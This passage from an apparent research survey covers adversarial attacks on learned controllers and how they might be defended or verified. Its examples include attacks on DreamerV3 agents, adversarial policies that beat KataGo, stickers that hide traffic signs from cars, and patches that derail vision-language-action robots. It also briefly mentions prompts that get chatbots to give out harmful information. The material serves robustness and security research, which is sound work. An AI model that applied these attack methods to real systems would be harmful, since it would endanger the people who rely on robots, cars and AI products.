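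BARPO agents still lost between 34% and 64% of their reward under the worst of six attacks, and a wider search might find stronger ones. Results for WocaR, a method that trains an additional network to estimate the worst-case reward, give some reason to expect this. On HalfCheetah, its reward was 2,270 in tests by Li and colleagues but −89 in tests by Andam and colleagues, with the same limit on the attacker. The number of attackers may not be the only cause of the difference, because Andam and colleagues wrote their own version of WocaR and left out a robustness term that earlier work had added to it.

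Advis reuses ordinary training runs to estimate how an agent would do under attack. In the paper that introduced it, Advis had the highest worst-case reward in all three reported tasks. On Hopper, though, it had the lowest reward without an attack, at 2,600 compared with 3,106 to 3,555 for the other five methods.

All these studies measure reward, which is only loosely related to safety. A low reward may mean that the robot fell over or that it ran slowly. None of the tests checks the kind of safety property that a verifier uses.

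### Defences added after training

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so some developers try to clean up the observations before they reach the policy. Mohan and colleagues tested such defences with their benchmark, RoAd-RL. They trained agents on a moon-landing task and a motorway driving task, using three common algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC). They ran 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, with limits ε of up to 0.05 on the input changes.

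PGD reduced the SAC lander's reward to 59% of normal, averaged over the different limits. Giving the policy the average of the last three observations raised this to 75%. Other defences did more harm than the attacks. FGSM alone reduced the DQN lander's reward to 79% of normal, but when a detector replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones, the reward fell far below zero, evidently because the detector was rejecting observations that the agent needed.

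The attacks in this benchmark are not very strong. Against the DQN lander, ten steps of PGD did less damage than the single step of FGSM, although PGD should be the better search. The step size may explain this. Each step is a tenth of ε, so PGD can change an input by the full ε only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. The attacks also target the policy alone, without accounting for the averaging defence. An attacker who knew about the averaging could keep a change in place for several observations, so the 75% is probably too optimistic.

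The PPO driving agent scored exactly 100% of its normal reward under every attack and every defence. A robust policy could produce this result, but so could one that always takes the same action regardless of its input.

Some newer agents have a memory that makes brief changes less effective. DreamerV3 builds a world model, an internal state that summarises past images and predicts what will happen next, and uses it to choose actions. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked a DreamerV3 agent that controls a simulated walker from camera images. They limited changes to 24/255, three times the usual limit for classifiers. An older attack that computes a new change for every frame lowered the reward by only 1.8%, because the internal state smoothed out changes that varied from frame to frame. One fixed pattern laid over every frame lowered the reward by 23%.

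CIVA combines the two approaches. It first attacks the agent offline and extracts the 32 patterns that most reduce the agent's estimate of future reward. During the real run, it changes only the mixture of these patterns, and does so gradually so that the effect builds up in the agent's memory. This lowered the walker's reward by 26%. A developer who tested the walker only with the older attack would have concluded that it was almost immune.

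## Failures of strong agents and of products in use

Most of the attackers discussed so far could alter what an agent observed, and the agents were of modest ability. Attacks can work without either condition. A Go program that plays far better than any human can lose to an opponent that only makes legal moves. Attacks have also worked on cars and robot arms, though they worked on cars much less often than laboratory results suggested.

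### Winning by lying on the ground

In the game You Shall Not Pass, one simulated humanoid tries to run to a finish line while another tries to block it. Both learned by self-play, training against earlier versions of each other for at least 680 million steps. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The frozen runner is part of the blocker's environment, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO) can train the blocker.

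The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the runner's input for the other player's position at a typical starting value. The blind runner won 99% of games against the new blocker but did worse than before against the normal one. The new blocker had evidently been winning by affecting what the runner saw, not by getting in its way.

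Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. The runner could therefore cope with most unfamiliar behaviour, but not with behaviour learned specifically to defeat it.

These inputs are a partial answer to Cordeiro and colleagues' objection that many inputs never come up in operation, because another body in the same simulated world produced every one of them by moving its joints. But they may be very rare when nobody is looking for them.

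The attack was weaker in other contests. In a sumo match between humanoids, an attacker that falls over loses, so it learned to kneel in a stable position. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the attacker, but the attackers trained against two other victims won only 62% and 45%, less than the best normal opponents. Attackers did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker controlling fewer values (15 joint positions instead of 24). A four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of values controlled.

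Training the runner further against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained another blocker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The second blocker lay down where the runner would trip over it, suggesting that the extra training had fixed the original weakness but left a different one.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

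The humanoids were clumsy compared with people, so a stronger agent might not have such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, and then searches through possible continuations. Its search is measured in visits per move, and with 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players.

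The attacker also combined a network with search, but it trained only on games against a frozen KataGo. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program trained by self-play uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. Wang and colleagues let the attacker run KataGo's network on any position but gave it no access to the weights. The attacker started with random weights and played against an early version of KataGo, then against stronger versions and deeper search as its win rate rose.

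The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but lost all 1,000 games against a version with a simple rule to prevent early passing.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the modified program and got a more serious result. The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually remains more than 99% confident of winning until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. Against the original KataGo, without the passing rule, the attacker's win rate fell only slowly as KataGo searched more:

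| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search does help, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker itself loses to human amateurs, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, used it to defeat KataGo in 2022. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would be almost certain to beat anyone.

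KataGo predictably has losing positions, since perfect play in Go is far beyond any computer, but they were surprisingly easy to reach. Training the attacker used about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and a human would avoid the mistake KataGo makes. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Such positions are therefore probably rare in ordinary games. The attacker's 97% win rate measures how reliably one opponent can steer the game to them, not what share of all positions KataGo misjudges.

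Separately trained Go programs share a weakness, whereas agents in Jumping World that differed only in their seed had unsafe inputs in different places. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players have used the strategy to beat both, along with FineArt and Sai. Because the programs share the weakness, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, and a developer could not count on removing it by training again with a new seed.

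### Three defences for Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with such rings, which made the program almost immune to the existing attacker. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against a May 2023 version with 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, then a new attacker trained against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The other used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer suspected that this led it to learn a rule for judging groups of stones that fails on large rings, so the researchers trained a Go program with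 a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

New attackers found weaknesses in all three:

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
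| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The ring attacks differ in ways that hardly matter to a human defender, but a program that had learned to stop one version often lost to the next.

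The defences did make attacks harder. The clearest example is the separately trained attacker, whose win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defended program searched eight times as much. That attacker was trained with less than 5% of the computation that went into the program, and more training might have made it stronger. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the defender searched and how much computation went into training the attacker.

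Tseng and colleagues still think a fully robust Go program may be possible. Defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, so training on a large enough collection of attacks could eventually leave nothing to exploit. The obstacle is finding enough attacks, since training the attackers in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers may resist the attack better than a pure transformer. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a mixed network with a convolutional one in 720 games each, all starting from positions that already contained a ring. The original attacker won 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. But this attacker had trained against KataGo and was not retrained against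 either network. Retraining had revived the attack on every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried, so the 23.9% probably understates how often a retrained attacker would beat the mixed network.

Another suggestion is to train against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of one program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several such methods in a two-player game and found that they generally produced policies harder to exploit than one trained alone. A newly trained opponent still learned to beat each of them in more than half of its games.

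The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026. Their ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, and these games are unlikely to reveal a weakness that all the networks share.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Many new cars use a camera to recognise traffic signs, and researchers have designed stickers that keep these systems from detecting a sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system on the road. In most other experiments, researchers attacked networks they had trained themselves.

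In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from major brands. They reproduced the three sticker attacks that had previously worked on networks they were not designed on, and designed each sticker on two public networks. Depending on what a car could recognise, they tried to hide STOP signs, 25 mph speed limit signs or both. They ran three test drives for each of the 30 resulting combinations.

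Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two worked every time, both on the same car's recognition of STOP signs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks moved from one network to another. One of the three attacks had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

Three drives are too few to rule out any single combination. By the formula used for the clean robot trials, an attack that fails three times in a row could still work up to 63% of the time. But the attacks failed in all 84 drives across the 28 combinations, so most combinations cannot have success rates near 63%.

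Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars remember a sign once they have recognised it. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. These three cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. If there are ten such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it works at all ten with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. The same memory makes it easier to create a false sign, because the car only has to be fooled once. If a fake sign has an independent 10% chance of fooling the car at each of ten moments, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

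But memory cannot explain all of the results, because the car that the stickers fooled has this memory and the one car without it resisted all six attacks. The stickers may have been poorly suited to the other cars' networks, which the researchers could not inspect. An attacker with access to a car's network might do better.

The test conditions were also narrow, with the cars driving at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts all cars from five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

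The study is nevertheless valuable because it reports the failed attacks along with the successful ones. A successful attack on one car shows that the car can fail, but readers cannot tell how many other cars or stickers would have given a different result. Even the 6.7% is a rate over attacks that the researchers selected as promising. It does not measure how often these cars miss ordinary signs, or what share of all possible camera images they would misread.

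### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and output a robot's movements. Developers build them from models that have already learned from large collections of images and text. (The safeguards of language models can fail too: as Scientific American reports, certain prompts make chatbots give out harmful information that their training should suppress.)

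The usual attack puts a printed patch in the camera's view. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, tested seven kinds of patch on OpenVLA, an openly available model, in the simulator LIBERO. They optimised each patch on one group of tasks, then tested it on that group and three others. The model's success rate never exceeded 10% and was usually 0%. This transfer makes the patches more worrying, because they work on tasks the attacker has never seen.

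Researchers often report the failure rate under attack as the attack's success rate, as *When Alignment Fails* (2025) does, but this counts failures that would have happened anyway. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports them separately. OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of runs without a patch, 39.5% with a harmless patch, 86.0% with a patch optimised without access to the model's internals, and 100% with one optimised with full access. The patch's design therefore matters a great deal, but blocking part of the view also causes some of the failures.

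A more capable model seems to resist adversarial patches better, but it still fails often. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), optimised patches caused OpenVLA-oft, an improved version of OpenVLA, to fail in 93.6% to 100% of runs, depending on the group of tasks. The stronger model π0 failed in 48.8% to 80.2%. With random patches, OpenVLA-oft failed in 10.0% to 32.0% of runs and π0 in 5.2% to 48.6%, so π0 was not consistently better at ignoring them.

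Attackers can also use a three-dimensional object instead of a flat patch. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) placed a textured ball 3 centimetres across in the scene and measured average drops in success of 31.2% to 39.9% for π0 and another model, RDT, over 13 tasks.

Physical robots fail in the same way. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a robot completed one task in 72% of 50 trials without an attack and in 12% with one. On a second task, its success rate fell from 58% to 8%. The attacker needed to see only the beginning of a run, but also needed some information from inside the model. In a demonstration in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, an arm carrying a slice of bread to a basket stopped when the researchers put the patch in view, continued when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back.

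A robot arm that stops has failed its task but may have harmed nobody, so these failure rates don't measure unsafe behaviour. The robot in the 50-trial experiment also failed 28% and 42% of the time without any attacker. Unlike KataGo or the Turtlebot agents, such a robot doesn't yet have a good record in ordinary use for an attack to cast doubt on.

A robot can detect some of these attacks. Wang and colleagues noticed that the patches distort the model's perception of the robot itself, for instance by creating features that resemble a second arm. Their defence uses the joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, then compares this with where the model's visual features place it. If the difference is large, the defence treats it as a sign of an attack and masks the suspicious parts of the image. When they designed new patches to evade the check, the patches disrupted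 the robot less. However, they tried only two evasion strategies, and the defence depends on the attacker being unable to alter the joint sensors.

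## Theorems on whether adversarial inputs must exist

Attacks work on so many kinds of network that researchers have looked for a mathematical reason why adversarial inputs must exist. The best-known theorems use the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where even a tiny set of errors lies close to most inputs. They explain much about image classifiers but very little about a robot with nine inputs, and none rules out a network that is safe on its whole domain.

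### Why a few errors are close to most inputs

Suppose that every input value is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a network makes errors on a share m of all inputs. Now widen the set of errors by adding every input within a Euclidean distance e of one. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the main tool of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, guarantees that the widened set contains at least a share

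Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + e)

of all inputs. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

For an error rate of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(0.001) is −3.09. Setting e = 3.09 gives Φ(0), or one half, so at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 3.09 of an error, wherever the errors are. At least 99.9% of inputs lie within 6.18.

The number of inputs doesn't appear in this formula. To see why, put the errors as far out of the way as possible, by letting the network fail exactly when its first input value exceeds 3.09. This happens for 0.1% of inputs. An attacker only has to raise that one value, and for the half of inputs where it is already positive, a rise of 3.09 is enough. The other values make no difference, however many there are. But the length of a typical input (the square root of the sum of its squared values) is about √n for n values, so the same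 3.09 is a small change to a picture and a huge one to a handful of sensor readings:

| Error rate | Distance within which half of all inputs have an error | Share of typical length, 9 inputs | 3,072 inputs | 150,528 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 78% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 103% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 158% | 8.6% | 1.2% |

The table also shows that lowering the error rate helps little. A network's error rate must be below about one in 3 billion for half of its inputs to be more than 6.18 from an error, which is twice the distance for an error rate of 0.1%.

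Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell whether a point was on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere of radius 1.3 around it. With 500 dimensions and 50 million training points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points. A gradient attack that never left the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a network misclassifies a fraction m of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(m)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this bound is 0.23 for an error rate of one in 10 million.

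### Nine inputs are too few

The guarantee is trivial for the Turtlebot's nine inputs because it allows an attacker to change an input by more than its own length. A change that large can turn the input into almost any other, so we would expect the attacker to be able to reach one that causes an error.

The result hardly changes for sensor readings, which fill a box rather than follow a bell curve. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar inequality for points spread evenly over a box with sides of length 1. If the error rate is 0.1%, half of all inputs lie within 1.23 of an error. For comparison, a typical input is about 16 from the centre of the box when each input consists of 3,072 numbers, but only 0.87 when it consists of nine.

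A more basic limitation applies to networks of any size. The inequality starts from an error rate above zero and shows how close the errors are. If m is 0, the guaranteed share is 0 at every distance. The theorem therefore assumes the June 2024 claim that the network has unsafe inputs.

Errors on the sphere task were avoidable. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose units square their inputs. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, so they could calculate whether it made any errors instead of searching for them. The network made none when trained on an unlimited supply of points. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 numbers that define the ellipsoid fell outside the range that rules out errors, although the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰.

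### Theorems that include perfect classifiers

Some theorems apply even to classifiers that make no errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates results that follow from a classifier's test errors from results that hold for every classifier. The second kind replaces the set of errors with the set of all inputs that get any label other than a given one. If no label covers more than half of the inputs, this set contains at least half of them, so most of the remaining inputs are a short distance from it.

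Fawzi and colleagues assume that a generator turns d random normal numbers into a picture, and that moving those numbers by a distance of 1 changes the picture by at most L. For any classifier, the share of pictures whose label switches after a change of length η or less is then at least

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²)).

With η = 2L, this is 83%. If the pictures are scaled to a typical length of about √d, a change of 2L is small whenever L is much smaller than √d. Fawzi and colleagues also show that many of these changes work on two accurate classifiers at once. If the classifiers disagree on at most 2% of pictures, a single change of length 2L or less switches both labels for at least 79% of pictures. This may help explain why pictures made to fool one network often fool another.

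However, a switched label can be correct. If a change turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, the classifier should change its answer. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that the different definitions of an adversarial input agree only if the classifier is accurate and small changes don't change the true label. Similarly, a robot's controller has to switch from turning to driving forward somewhere in its input space, and proving that most inputs lie near the switch doesn't show that the switch is in an unsafe place.

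The way researchers measure a change matters too. The half of the box in which the first value is below 0.5 grows to cover only 53% of the box when it is widened in every direction by 8/255, the usual limit for small photographs. A classifier that used only the first value would therefore be robust on nearly all inputs. Shafahi and colleagues note that their guarantees on the box are particularly weak for this kind of limit, and that sets like this one show that the weakness is real. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. The theorems also need not apply to a classifier that may answer "don't know", although an attacker could then alter images to get that answer.

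### Real images are not spread out evenly

The theorems for perfect classifiers apply only when each class is spread widely over the input space. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves a kind of converse, that a robust classifier can exist only if most of at least one class is concentrated in a very small volume.

Real images are extremely concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class in three collections of images as e^(−λn), where n is the number of input values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. With λ = 0.80, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees adversarial inputs only once the typical change to each value reaches about half of the full brightness range. Actual attacks needed changes of about 1% or less. The volume estimates are rough, because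 each class had only a few hundred or a few thousand original images and the researchers had to add altered copies, but only an enormous error could close that gap. Concentration alone doesn't make a robust classifier possible, since the classes must also be far enough apart, and nobody knows how to check this for real images.

Human vision provides another objection, because the bound of Fawzi and colleagues covers any classifier, including a person. If people are not fooled by such small changes, then natural images cannot come from a smooth generator that takes many random numbers as input, as Fawzi and colleagues conclude. Their bound also does not rule out networks much more robust than the ones they tested. Under the bound, any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images by changes of up to 10% of the image's norm. Changes of 0.02% were enough for ordinary networks, and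 0.2%, a fiftieth of the bound, was enough for an adversarially trained one.

Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap for handwritten digits. They constructed a set that contained 1% of the images but was on average 6.59 away from an image. The errors of an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% were on average 1.3 away.

The geometric argument works much better for noisy photographs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added Gaussian noise to images, so the noisy copies satisfy the theorem's assumption by construction. In one example, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.08, and a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". If the border of the poodle region were flat, it would be 0.08 × 3.09, or about 0.25, from the original. An attack found a "poodle" at a distance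 of 0.19, while the noise had a typical length of 31.4. For all five networks tested, the distance from noisy images to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. Given how often these networks fail in noise, we should expect errors nearby, but the theorem doesn't explain why they fail in noise.

It is still unclear how much of the vulnerability comes from the number of values in each input. Shafahi and colleagues compared enlarged handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs. Images in both sets have about 3,100 values and fall into ten classes, but classifiers of the photographs were far easier to fool. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs.

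Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on images of the same subject matter at different resolutions. Going from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels raised the number of values per image 39-fold. The mean squared change per value that fooled the most robust network on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures. It would have fallen 39-fold if an attack needed the same total length at every resolution. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if the larger images were only enlargements with duplicated pixels, the best possible classifier would be exactly as robust per value as on the smaller ones. The measured results lie between these two cases. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

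### Smooth networks need more parameters

Another group of theorems concerns the size of the network. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If this constant is small, a small attack cannot change the output much.

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) consider a network with p parameters trained on n examples, each with d input values. They prove that if the network fits noisy labels with error below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least about √(nd/p). Fitting the examples smoothly, with a small Lipschitz constant, therefore takes about nd parameters, roughly d times as many as fitting them at all.

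The proof is a counting argument. A smooth function hardly varies over most of a space of high dimension d, so a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so one of them is likely to match only if p is at least about nd/L². About nd parameters are also enough, because a function can place a smooth bump at each example, using d numbers for the position and one for the label.

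Bubeck and Sellke compare this law with earlier experiments on 60,000 handwritten digits. They guess that the images effectively vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, so the law would require 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For the photograph collection ImageNet, they estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

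The law gives a minimum size, but a network that large may still not be robust. It assumes noisy labels, parameters of moderate size and data that are spread out much as in the geometric theorems. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption about the data. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant then falls to about √(n/p), so for some data about n parameters may be enough for robustness.

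Wu and colleagues also prove that, however large the network, any function that fits the noise has a Lipschitz constant of at least about n^(1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of inputs. When many examples crowd into a small space, the function must change steeply between neighbours with different labels. For a million examples, n^(1/d) is 1,000 with two inputs, 4.6 with nine, and barely above 1 with 3,072. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects this limit to performance on new data. It shows that a smooth function that fits the noise does worse under attack on new data than on its training data, provided the attack is small enough.

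Unlike the geometric theorems, the n^(1/d) limit gets stronger as the input dimension d falls, but it still doesn't account for unsafe controllers. A reinforcement learning agent has no fixed set of noisy labels to memorise, and a steep function can be safe. The repaired one-sensor robot is safe on every input even though its output rises ten times as fast as its sensor reading.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

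A robust classifier may exist even if training doesn't find it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) distinguishes this possibility from the claim that no robust classifier exists, and gives three possible reasons training might fail to find one: too few examples, too little computation, and training methods that are not yet good enough.

Learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an ordinary one. Schmidt and colleagues described a task in which one example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows at least like √d, where d is the number of inputs. For 3,072 inputs, √d is about 55, and for nine it is 3. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* shows that, in principle, a number proportional to d is enough. In the worst case, Wu and colleagues prove that for every learning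 algorithm there is some data distribution on which learning a smooth and accurate function takes exponentially many examples in d. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* argues that computation is the second obstacle, because the data can contain enough information for a robust classifier that no practical algorithm can extract.

Wu and colleagues cite a result by Montasser and colleagues that robust learning is possible for a wide range of classifier families, but that the learner sometimes has to return a classifier from outside the family. A developer who insists on one architecture could therefore fail to find a robust classifier, even when a combination of several networks would be robust.

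The two spheres are a simple case in which robustness is possible but hard to train. A classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15 is always right, and no change shorter than 0.15 can fool it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier from the distances between examples. It also cites the finding by Gilmer and colleagues that standard networks are extremely difficult to train robustly on this task in high dimensions.

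Networks can also be vulnerable because of how they are built. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns untrained networks with random weights, and cites proofs that some trained two-layer networks also have adversarial inputs. These results apply to particular kinds of network, so another design or training method might avoid the problem.

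### Why controllers with few inputs fail

None of these theorems explains why nearly all the Turtlebot agents broke a collision property. A more likely explanation is that training determines an agent's behaviour where there is plenty of data but leaves the decision boundary slightly misplaced in situations the agent rarely encounters.

Even with only two sensor readings, a robot can learn a rule that rarely fails in the conditions common in training but is unsafe elsewhere. Suppose its front sensor gives a reading d and its side sensor a reading s, both between 0 and 1. It must not drive forward when d is at most 0.2, whatever s is. During training the robot is mostly in open spaces, where s is above 0.5, and it learns to drive forward when d exceeds 0.14 + 0.08s. For s between 0.5 and 1, this threshold is within 0.02 of the correct value and rarely causes a collision. At s = 0 the threshold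 is 0.14, so the robot drives forward when it is much too close to the obstacle. The inputs on which it wrongly drives forward fill 2.25% of the domain, and eight-ninths of them have s below 0.5.

Corsi and colleagues found that agents trained with different seeds fail in different places, and that the unsafe regions move as training continues. Both findings fit this explanation, because if the training data don't determine where the boundary runs in a corner, it is left to chance. If agents took risks mainly because the risks increased their reward, we would expect agents with different seeds to learn the same risks.

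The sphere task gives some support from the opposite case. Its training points were spread evenly over both spheres, so no region was neglected. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 to 90 dimensions, their attack found no errors in the trained networks. The attack may have missed some, but the contrast with the Turtlebot agents is suggestive.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed how training to minimize average loss can create errors. They started the ellipsoid network from a solution with no errors and continued training. The average loss on test points kept falling, but within 1,000 steps an attack could find errors, because greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss and a few bad points barely raise it. That network had 500 inputs, which gave it more ways to be accurate on average but wrong in places, so the effect may be weaker in a small controller.

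If the problem is inputs that training neglected, more training on them should help. The hill-climbing car experiments of König and colleagues are a direct but small test of this. Extra training at starting positions where the proof had failed led to complete proofs somewhat more often than ordinary training did, but the difference could be due to chance.

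## What verification tools can prove in 2026

The theorems don't settle whether a particular network has unsafe inputs, so each network has to be checked. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between verifiers, is the best public record of what such checks can do. In 2026 the winner solved 94% of the problems in the main track, but most of the image problems covered only tiny changes to a single picture.

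### Instances, time limits and points

Each question in the competition is an "instance", made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The property might be that a classifier is locally robust around one image. Related instances form a benchmark, whose time limits usually add up to six hours or less. That leaves 100 seconds for each image in one benchmark and an average of 20 minutes in another.

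A verifier earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer, so they can catch a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample.

### Results of the 2026 competition

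The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of the 3,373 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,182. It gave one wrong answer and left 208 instances open. Ladner and colleagues report the results by benchmark:

| What the verifier checked | Instances | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a large photo classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
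| Photo classifiers with 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photo classifier with 200 classes | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Classifiers of digits and small photos | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
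| 14 other benchmarks | 1,218 | 946 | 269 | 3 |

The last row includes the wrong answer, as well as the aircraft and control benchmarks. All but three of the 209 unsolved instances come from the nine image benchmarks in the table.

These percentages do not measure how robust networks usually are, because the benchmarks' proposers chose which instances to include. For the vision transformers, they removed every image for which a strong attack found an adversarial input and every image on which simple bounds could already prove the network robust.

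Proofs remain much harder to get than counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, ran a gradient attack and then computed linear bounds, first in a simple form and then in an optimised one, without any splitting. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many.

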